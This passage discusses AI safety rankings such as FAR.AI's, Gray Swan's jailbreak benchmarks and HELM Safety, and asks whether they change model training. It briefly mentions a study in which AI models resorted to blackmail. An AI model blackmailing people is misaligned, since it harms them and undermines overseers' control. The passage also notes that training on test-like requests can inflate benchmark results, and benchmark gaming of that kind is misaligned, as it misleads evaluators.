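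The subtitle of FAR.AI's announcement states that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This is largely right for misuse, because a criminal can choose whichever model complies. Raising the best model's refusal rate from 96% to 98% would therefore do little for the public, while an improvement at the bottom of the table could matter a great deal. Leaderboards usually draw attention to first place. A safety ranking that set a minimum standard, as FAR.AI wants to do, would put more of the pressure on the developers of the least safe models.

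Makers of rankings can also choose not to average results. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each of its 17 benchmarks, including resistance to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, so readers can see which risk a result concerns. It keeps the test items private to limit contamination.

There is little evidence so far that these rankings have changed any model. No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it retrained or delayed a model because of its place in a safety ranking. The Arena and Artificial Analysis rankings are too new to have had much effect by early December 2026. HELM Safety has existed for two years, and developers may have responded to it, but the high pass rates on three of its tests are equally consistent with developers training their models to refuse harmful requests for their own reasons, as they were already doing before HELM Safety existed.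 Arena's report of improvement across generations is also weak evidence of an effect, since most of the models it compares were in development before the index appeared.

Anthropic changed its training after the blackmail study, but that study involved no ranking. Better evidence that rankings affect training would come from a laboratory's release notes, or from comparing the models at the bottom of Arena's agent ranking with their next versions. If M3.1 Flash's successor complied much less often with Arena's 735 requests, researchers would still need to test it on new ones, because training on similar requests could produce the same improvement.
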